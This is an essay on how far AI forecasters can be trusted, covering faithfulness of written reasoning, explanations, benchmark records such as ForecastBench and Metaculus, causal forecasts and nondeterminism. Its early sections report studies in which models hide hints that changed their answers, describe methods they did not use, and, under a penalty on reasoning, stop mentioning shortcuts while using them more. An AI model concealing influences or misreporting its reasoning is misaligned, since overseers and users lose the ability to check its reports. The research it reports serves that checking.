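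Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models whose parameters are public. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double its rate in Anthropic's study, and Young thinks this is partly because the hints were more explicit. With a different classifier, the overall rate was 82.6%. These rates depend too much on the test for a user to infer how often a given forecaster will hide what influenced its forecast.

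Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and a user may see only the answer. Young also compared the two with a rough keyword count and found the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who reads only an AI forecaster's summary may therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned in its working.

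Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, because a model's written reasoning can be incomplete without being false, just as a doctor's notes leave out most of what she noticed. They agree that the reasoning need not record every computation, but they expect it to include the causes that mattered. In these tests, the omitted item is usually what changed the answer.

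Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models sometimes argued for "yes" both when asked whether X was bigger than Y and when asked separately whether Y was bigger than X. A user can run a similar check on a forecaster by asking for the chance that colds will halve and, in a fresh session, the chance that they won't. The two answers should add up to about 100%.

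Anthropic researchers have also compared a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with its internal computation. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns, such as the approximate sum of a number near 36 and one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one. An AI forecaster asked why it chose 7% could likewise describe a textbook method it had not used.

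### When written reasoning deserves more trust

Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model could not have reached that answer without it. Researchers test for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error, then checking whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but also work in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which describes an experiment with inserted errors, names task difficulty in its title as one factor in which of these happens. FutureSearch's system probably needed its research, since it had to read about a new project before it could judge the plan, but it may not have needed any written steps to choose 7% over 15%.

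An explanation can also be judged by whether it predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. They suspected that the variable names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. After they renamed the variables "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which is good evidence that they were right.

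They then tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders like the one used on GraphCast. Another AI model had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour, and its predictions were no better with any of the tools than when it read the conversation alone. For now, someone who wants to know what drove an answer may learn more by changing the question than by looking inside the model. She could ask FutureSearch's system to assume that most people would use the sprays, and see whether its forecast rises. Answers vary between runs, so one try would prove little. Thirty runs of each version, the number Karvonen's team used, would cost $480 at Alexander's price.

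Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) in October, along with a safety report on the model. The report describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), mentions of such shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

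This was one small run, but the mechanism is simple. The model was penalized for mentioning shortcuts, and it could easily avoid the penalty by not mentioning them. Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, according to another passage of the report quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon* on the blog thezvi. A forecasting company that rewarded its system for giving reasons that customers find convincing could have the same problem.

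### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An incomplete explanation could still be useful if it helped people notice the AI's mistakes. Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues tested this in 2021 with more than 1,600 online workers, who judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Some workers saw its answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The AI's help made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

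Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues ran a harder test in 2023, with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model, and for biased models they could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

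| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the heat maps, clinicians recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, so many may not have known what to look for. The cases were also presented in an online survey, so the clinicians could not examine the patients as they could have at the bedside.

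In a 2024 trial, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice supposedly from an AI. They explained the advice either by marking the relevant area of the X-ray or by showing similar past cases. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked area were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw past cases. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Marking the area mostly made good advice more persuasive and did not help physicians reject bad advice.

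Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues found that explanations can help people reject an AI's wrong answers. In five experiments with 731 people, published in 2023, participants had to find the exit of a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves. In the hardest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made the answer much quicker to check. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right.

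Explanations may have had disappointing results elsewhere because many don't let people check the answer. Anyone can see whether a line drawn through a maze hits a wall, but a heat map of a lung doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia. Sources let readers check at least the factual claims behind a forecast. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations in a language model's answers made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources. FutureSearch's list of sources is therefore probably more useful for catching mistakes than its argument is. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 human–AI experiments found no reliable gain, on average, from adding explanations.

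Explanations can also lead people to reject a correct answer. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024) discusses a study in which Qiao Jin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision on medical image questions. In 35.5% of the cases where the model chose the right diagnosis, its reasoning was flawed, often because it had misdescribed the image. A doctor who noticed the error could reasonably have rejected the diagnosis.

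### Forecasts that come without reasons

Decision models give no reasons, so they can't give misleading ones, and some produce more accurate confidence estimates than generative models, which can write text. In Subramanian's text-judging test, the four best-calibrated decision models had average calibration gaps of 1.9 to 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 to 8.7 for four generative models. Judging texts is a different task from forecasting events, so this result shows only that a model can be well calibrated without giving reasons.

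A user who gets only a number depends entirely on such tests. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 exam questions. When Jev and another model, Solar Decide, were at least 90% confident in an answer, their confidence averaged about 98%, but Jev was right 98.3% of the time and Solar Decide 89.2%. A doctor looking at a single answer would see the same 98% from both. The best decision model also answered fewer questions correctly overall than the best generative model (89.1% against 96.9%), so leaving out the reasoning may reduce accuracy.

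### Reasons as a means of contesting a decision

Defenders of explanations can reply that explanations have purposes besides accuracy. Someone refused a loan wants to know whether the lender treated her case correctly, and a low error rate across thousands of other applicants doesn't settle that. She needs something specific to dispute, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed. Barot points out that a bare score is hard to challenge, because proposing a different one usually means redoing the inference that produced it. This is an argument for giving reasons even if they never improve a forecast, and it is part of the case for a legal right to an explanation.

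Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell suggested in 2017 that people could get grounds for a challenge without seeing inside a model. The lender would tell the applicant what would have changed the result. In the earlier example, it could say that her risk would have been 17% instead of 26% if she had missed one payment instead of three. If two of the missed payments were recorded in error, she can send her bank statements and ask for a new score. The lender can find what would have changed the result by running the model again with different inputs, even if the model is opaque or is a decision model that gives no reasons.

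If an explanation is meant to help an applicant get a different decision, the reason it gives has to be true of the model. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a risk below 25%. It turns down an applicant whose risk is 26% and tells her only that her three missed payments were the main reason. She proves that one of them was recorded by mistake, but her risk stays at 26% and the lender turns her down again. Paying off one month of debt would have brought her risk below 25%, but the lender's explanation didn't mention debt.

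## Judging a forecaster by its record

People who can't check how a system reached a forecast can still check how often its earlier forecasts came true. The National Hurricane Center did this with DeepMind's model, and doctors do it with drugs whose workings are unclear. This method only works if the forecaster has already handled many similar cases with known outcomes. Whatever made those forecasts accurate must still apply to the next case. Hurricane tracks meet these requirements, but many questions that governments and companies now put to language-model forecasters don't.

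### How many forecasts it takes

Luck can easily hide the difference between two good forecasters. The cleanest comparison gives both the same questions and, for each question, subtracts one forecaster's squared gap from the other's. The average of these paired differences is the difference between their Brier scores. To detect it, a tester needs about this many questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

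Here d is the true difference and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, or how much they vary from question to question. The 1.96 sets the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80%. If d is 0.01 and s is 0.10, the formula gives 7.84 × 100, or 784 resolved questions. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many.

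The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, but elections held on the same day are related because a late swing can move many of them together. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by professional superforecasters, compared its forecasts for 16 US Senate races with prices on the betting site Polymarket. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, counting the undecided race in Alaska as a Democratic win. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%, and he won. If he had lost, the gap between the two scores would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

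### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks the institute sets 500 yes/no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. Software writes half the questions from public data series. The other half, called "market questions", come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives an example of each. One of the software-written questions asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its recent average, and a market question asked whether the United States would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026.

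The human scores in the comparison come from a single set of questions, which 39 superforecasters answered on 21 July 2024. The AI systems in today's rankings have answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market's price and subtracts that from the forecaster's squared error.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows how the superforecasters' market score was calculated. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, their average squared error was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. The institute then adds the average market error across all questions, 0.0769, to get 0.0596. It subtracts the square root of that from 1 and multiplies by 100, which gives 75.6. On this scale, always answering 50% would score about 50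 and perfect foresight would score 100. The overall score is the average of the market and dataset scores, so those 57 questions count for as much as the superforecasters' 521 dataset questions.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value for each system, which is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually claim a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first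 time an AI system had done so.

A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that the test was too small to separate them. Even if both sides had answered the same 57 market questions, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the test would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was 0.037 or more. In October 2025 the best model trailed the superforecasters by 0.02, which the institute counted as a real lead for the humans.

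The scores themselves are better evidence of parity. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports an overall score of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, and an average of 62.8 for ordinary people. But these comparisons all depend on the adjustment for difficulty, and the institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time.

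### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment has a commercial reason to dispute the finding, but most of its objections are about facts anyone can check. Its *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the announcement, objects that improving machines are being compared with forecasts people made two years earlier. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although a large randomised study had found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that each question drew about eight superforecasters on average, while even a basic commercial order involves at least 16.

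These objections limit what the benchmark can show, though they don't make the AI systems' absolute scores any worse. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters working quickly and alone, so it provides little evidence on whether a ministry should replace a team that debates a question for a week.

Good Judgment also doubts that the questions need much judgement. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and a system can do fairly well on both by looking up data. Early results on the dataset questions have also been unstable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary table, which covers only those questions, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April as more questions resolved. By July, 17 systems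 ranked above the superforecasters on that table.

The institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. No results had appeared by early December, so the human data in the comparison still date from July 2024.

### Beating the price on the screen

Entrants in the main ForecastBench ranking can see the market price from ten days before their forecast is due. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying the price is a sensible way to get a good score, since markets are usually accurate, but it is useless to a customer who can read the price for free.

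Dominus therefore tested whether each of the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions had done better than the market. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did reliably better. The correction matters because luck alone will make a few entrants look good. Before it, about 437 were clearly worse than the market. If the other 90 had no real advantage, about two of them would still appear to beat the market by chance, and two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017).

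Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve a test of their own because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the human benchmark since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had picked out Cassi's system for scoring well on many of the same questions.

The institute's own test models did much better when they were given the market price. On the same questions, their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models use simple prompts and are weaker than specialised systems such as Cassi's, so the figures don't show how the best systems would do without a price. But a hospital or ministry usually asks about things that nobody is betting on, and a record earned with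 access to market prices is weak evidence of how well a system would forecast those.

Comparing scores from different dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and couldn't change. The institute uses the average market error to calculate everyone's score, and that average had risen as new questions joined the pool. Comparing an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have understated the AI's relative performance.

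### The Metaculus Cup and a stricter contest

Live tournaments avoid the two-year gap by giving people and machines the same questions at the same time. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the forecasting site Metaculus's summer cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who forecast things like the price of Brent crude. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on his bot and beat four startups with more than $15 million in funding between them.

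A cup has only about fifty questions, however, and Astral Codex Ten notes that luck plays a large part. By the formula above, fifty questions can reliably separate two forecasters only if their Brier scores differ by at least about 0.04. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is probably lucky as well as skilled. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writing in Telling the Future (2026), likens such results to exhibition matches. The fact that AIs took three of the top five places is more informative than which AI came first, though the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

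Metaculus also runs a contest between bots and ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and picks the ten-bot team by its results on other questions, so the bots can't qualify through luck on the contest questions. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). For example, the bots score about −1.3 if they gave the event 79% and the professionals gave it 80%.

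| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead over the bots almost disappeared between mid-2025 and early 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the lead that remained in the summer, so the result doesn't show which team is better. Metaculus asked both teams 99 questions in the spring. Judging by that contest's margin of error, detecting a difference as small as 1.25 would take more than 1,600 questions. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

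This is stronger evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench provides, because both teams answered the same questions in the same weeks. The professionals could also see and discuss one another's forecasts, which partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. But most of the questions resolved within a few months, so the contest gives little evidence about longer-range forecasts.

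### Single decisions and distant dates

Good records are most useful to someone who makes the same kind of decision many times. A lender with 10,000 borrowers will benefit from a slightly better forecaster because lucky and unlucky cases roughly cancel out. But a mayor who has to decide once whether to evacuate a city gets only one outcome. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% and another says 50%. There is a 30% chance that the flood won't come, and then the worse forecaster will get the better score. The mayor is right to prefer the forecaster with the better record, but can't tell from the record whether that forecaster is wrong this time.

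Forecasts about distant dates are harder to judge because the outcomes don't exist yet. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment pointed out in April that only a fraction of its questions had resolved, mostly short-term ones. Good results over a few months don't guarantee good results over years, since accuracy usually falls as forecasts look further ahead. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over AI when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. FutureSearch will presumably have replaced its system many times before anyone can score its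 forecast about colds in 2040.

### Forecasts about what happens if people act

Decision makers often want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some condition is met, such as the probability of a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. A forecaster's record on conditional forecasts builds up slowly, because each one can be scored only if its condition is met. If a government asks what will happen under each of four policies, it can later check at most one of the answers.

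*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters in November 2026, and the institute was working on a better test. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

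Even a perfect record on conditional questions could mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose a health minister is thinking of closing schools during flu outbreaks to keep hospitals from overflowing. One outbreak in five is severe, and past ministers closed schools in 80% of severe outbreaks and 10% of mild ones. These are the chances that hospitals overflow:

| Outbreak | Schools closed | Schools open |
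|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 70% |
| Mild | 5% | 10% |

Closing schools helps in both severe and milder outbreaks. But most closures happen in severe outbreaks, so hospitals overflow in 35% of the outbreaks with closed schools and only 13% of those with open schools. A forecaster who didn't yet know how severe the next outbreak would be could give those two figures as conditional forecasts, and hospitals would overflow at those rates. A minister who took the figures as the effects of her decision would keep the schools open. She needs a causal forecast, which compares the same outbreaks under both policies. Hospitals would overflow in 14% of outbreaks if she always closed schools and in 22% if she never did.

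Forecasters can sometimes build a causal forecast from conditional ones by asking separately about severe and mild outbreaks and averaging the answers, weighted by how common each kind is. It is hard to know which other factors to separate. An AI system can work through many more combinations than people can (ten yes/no factors make 1,024). Alexander says at least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

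Checking a forecast of a decision's effects is even harder, because nobody can rerun an outbreak with the schools open to see what difference closing them made. The Forecasting Research Institute is addressing this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can observe both what usually follows a decision and what it causes. A good score would show that a system can tell the two apart in a world with fixed rules. It would be weaker evidence that the system could do so for school closures, where it would first have to work out which factors matter.

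### When conditions change

A forecaster's record in one place may not hold in another, as a well-known failure in American hospitals shows. Epic, which supplies many hospitals with patient-record software, also offered them a model that forecasts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from elsewhere. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues reported an AUROC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level they used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

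The study used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, which may account for part of the gap. The model also counted orders for antibiotics among its inputs, so some of its high scores reflected what a doctor already suspected. In 2024 Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues examined this problem in the original model, again at Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, including those after sepsis had set in. It fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

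Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address the known faults, but local training means that hospitals can have different versions. Michigan's results are for the old model, and even if the new one did well at one hospital, others would have to check it on their own patients.

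Even in one place, a forecaster may face conditions that its record doesn't cover. In a 2025 study, Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues tested several learned weather models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, on heat, cold and wind that broke every record in the models' training data. These models often beat the main European physics-based model in ordinary tests, but the physics-based model was consistently better on the record-breaking events. The learned models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Their good average scores didn't reveal this weakness because such events are too rare to affect the average much.

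Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the cause directly in another 2025 study. They retrained FourCastNet, a learned weather model, after removing all hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 or above from its data. It forecast global weather about as well as before, but it couldn't forecast Category 5 storms and predicted weaker ones instead. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This may help explain why DeepMind's model did well on Hurricane Melissa, which was extreme for Jamaica but resembled storms from other places in the model's training data. Forecasters can't count on the same success with a storm stronger than any on record.

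Forecasters of world events faced a similar break in 2026. That summer, Alexander reports, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize announced in 2000. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the one about the equations of fluid flow, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's AI. Independent mathematicians and a proof-checking organisation confirmed the proof, Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*.

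One such miss doesn't discredit a forecaster, but forecasts about AI have tended to err in the same direction, by underestimating progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of these forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. These errors may all come from the unexpected speed of progress, so they shouldn't count as separate failures. Some experts told Alexander they saw no special problem with forecasts about AI.

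The 5% forecast had some basis, since one solution in about 25 years works out at 4% a year. But the interviewer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* remarks that one solved problem out of seven isn't much to go on. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". About 70% of questions on its site resolve "no", so this habit helps a forecaster build a good record. It also makes the forecaster slow to recognise when a field has begun to move much faster, and nobody could have seen that weakness from the earlier scores.

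## Why the same case can get different forecasts

One system can give a borrower two different risk scores for the same application on the same afternoon. Two lenders with equally accurate models can also reach opposite conclusions about her, even if each model gives the same answer every time. When forecasts vary in these ways, a model's good track record is a weaker guide to her own case.

### Sampling and temperature

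A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token it could write next, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Engineers call this sampling. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Suppose a forecaster is about to write either 48% or 52%, and the score for 48% is higher by 0.5. At a temperature of 1, it writes 48% in 62% of runs, and at a temperature of 0.5, in 73%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

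If one run starts by searching for oil prices and another for tanker traffic, they read different pages and may end with different forecasts. Users can't always turn sampling off by setting the temperature to zero. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested language models on removing identifying details from medical notes. They set the temperature to zero for every model except Claude Opus 4.8, because Amazon's cloud service did not accept the setting for that model.

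### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each sum. This means the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds the 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does billions of such sums, and a tiny difference can change which token has the highest score.

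Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of addition changes. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the long sums differently for large and small batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so a user who sends the same question twice can get different answers. The Lab also found that a common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, doesn't apply to the operations a language model normally uses to produce text. Those operations give identical results when the computer repeats exactly the same work.

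To measure the effect, the Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All of the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so counting different texts can exaggerate how much the answers differ in substance.

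The Lab then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten software was slower. On a smaller model, it took 55 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary software, and an improved version took 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a similar mode for SGLang, open-source software for running language models, which slows it by about 34% on average. The mode can also make sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero. The user supplies a seed, a number from which the software generates all its random choices, and reusing the seed reproduces those choices.

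Some trained models are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input. A trained network has fixed parameters and performs a fixed series of calculations, so a company that controls the software and hardware can run it reproducibly. In a score like eCART, the same patient record follows the same branches of the trees every time. Of the 13 decision models that Freyer and colleagues tested on medical exam questions, four returned exactly the same probabilities in all three runs.

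### How much the answers vary

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) measured this variation in *CFOs Meet LLMs*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to play a particular company's finance chief on a particular date and forecast how that person had answered a survey question about optimism, on a scale from 0 to 100. They requested each of the 6,075 forecasts three times. The standard deviation among the three answers averaged 2.2 points. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts came from differences between cases and 4% from rerunning the same case. Averaging the three answers cut the share from rerunning to 1.5%.

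For most purposes that is a small amount of noise, but an average across thousands of cases can hide larger changes in some of them. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran questions 50 times on each of four models, alongside varying numbers of other questions, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Variation increased with the number of questions run together, but not with model size.

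The formula for turning scores into probabilities explains the pattern. With two possible tokens, the probability of the first depends only on the difference between their scores. If rounding increases that difference by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.525, but a probability of 0.990 rises only to 0.991. The study measured the probabilities of words, not events, but the probabilities from any model that uses this formula should be least stable when the model is least certain.

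Decision models' answers vary less than one might expect from text generators. Subramanian sent about 50 requests twice to each of five models. Four gave the same verdict both times on every request, and the fifth, d1-ultra, did so on 96% of them. The probabilities were less steady, with average changes ranging from zero for a model from Perplexity to 0.039 for d1-ultra, whose largest single change was 0.111.

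Individual answers can also change while the accuracy score stays nearly the same. In the three runs by Freyer and colleagues, Jev got between 1,120 and 1,124 of the 1,273 questions right, but its answer changed at least once on 24 questions.

### When a small change crosses a threshold

Small changes in a forecast matter when an action depends on a cut-off. Suppose a hospital's software calls the critical care team whenever a forecast reaches 0.50. For one patient, forecasts from repeated runs are normally distributed with an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The cut-off is (0.50 − 0.49) / 0.02 = 0.5 standard deviations above the average, so about 31% of runs will trigger a call. Two runs for this patient would lead to different decisions about 43% of the time. If the average were 0.40 instead, the cut-off would be five standard deviations away and a rerun would almost never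 change the decision.

Averaging several runs narrows the spread, because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs:

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of reaching 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.010 | 16% |
| 9 | 0.007 | 7% |
| 25 | 0.004 | 0.6% |

Averaging makes the decision repeatable, but it can still be wrong. A patient whose forecast is 0.49 is in almost the same danger as one whose forecast is 0.51, and 25 runs only show which side of the cutoff her forecast usually falls on. A hospital could instead send anyone with a forecast between, say, 0.45 and 0.55 to a doctor.

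### Equally accurate models that disagree

A model that always gives the same forecast for the same case still depends on choices and chance in its training. Engineers often set a network's parameters to random values before training, then show it the data in random order. They also train it on one particular sample of past cases. Changing the starting values, the order or the sample can produce a different model with the same overall accuracy.

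Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give a simple example, retold here with borrowers. A lender knows two yes/no facts about 100 past customers, and everyone for whom exactly one fact was true defaulted. The lender wants a rule that adds points for each fact and compares the total with a cut-off. No such rule gets all four groups right, but four different rules each get three of them right:

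| Facts true (25 people each) | What happened | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Repaid | Repay | Repay | Repay | Default |
| Second only | Defaulted | Default | Default | Repay | Default |
| First only | Defaulted | Default | Repay | Default | Default |
| Both | Repaid | Default | Repay | Repay | Repay |

All four rules are 75% accurate, so the lender can't choose between them on accuracy. But any two of them give different answers for 50 people, and whichever rule the lender picks, every person would get a different answer under at least one of the others.

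Predictive multiplicity is the existence of such models: equally accurate overall, but in conflict about particular cases. Marx and colleagues proposed two measures of it. They start with a baseline model h₀ and consider every competing model h whose error rate is at most slightly higher. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change. *Discrepancy* is the largest share that any single competing model would change:

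ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

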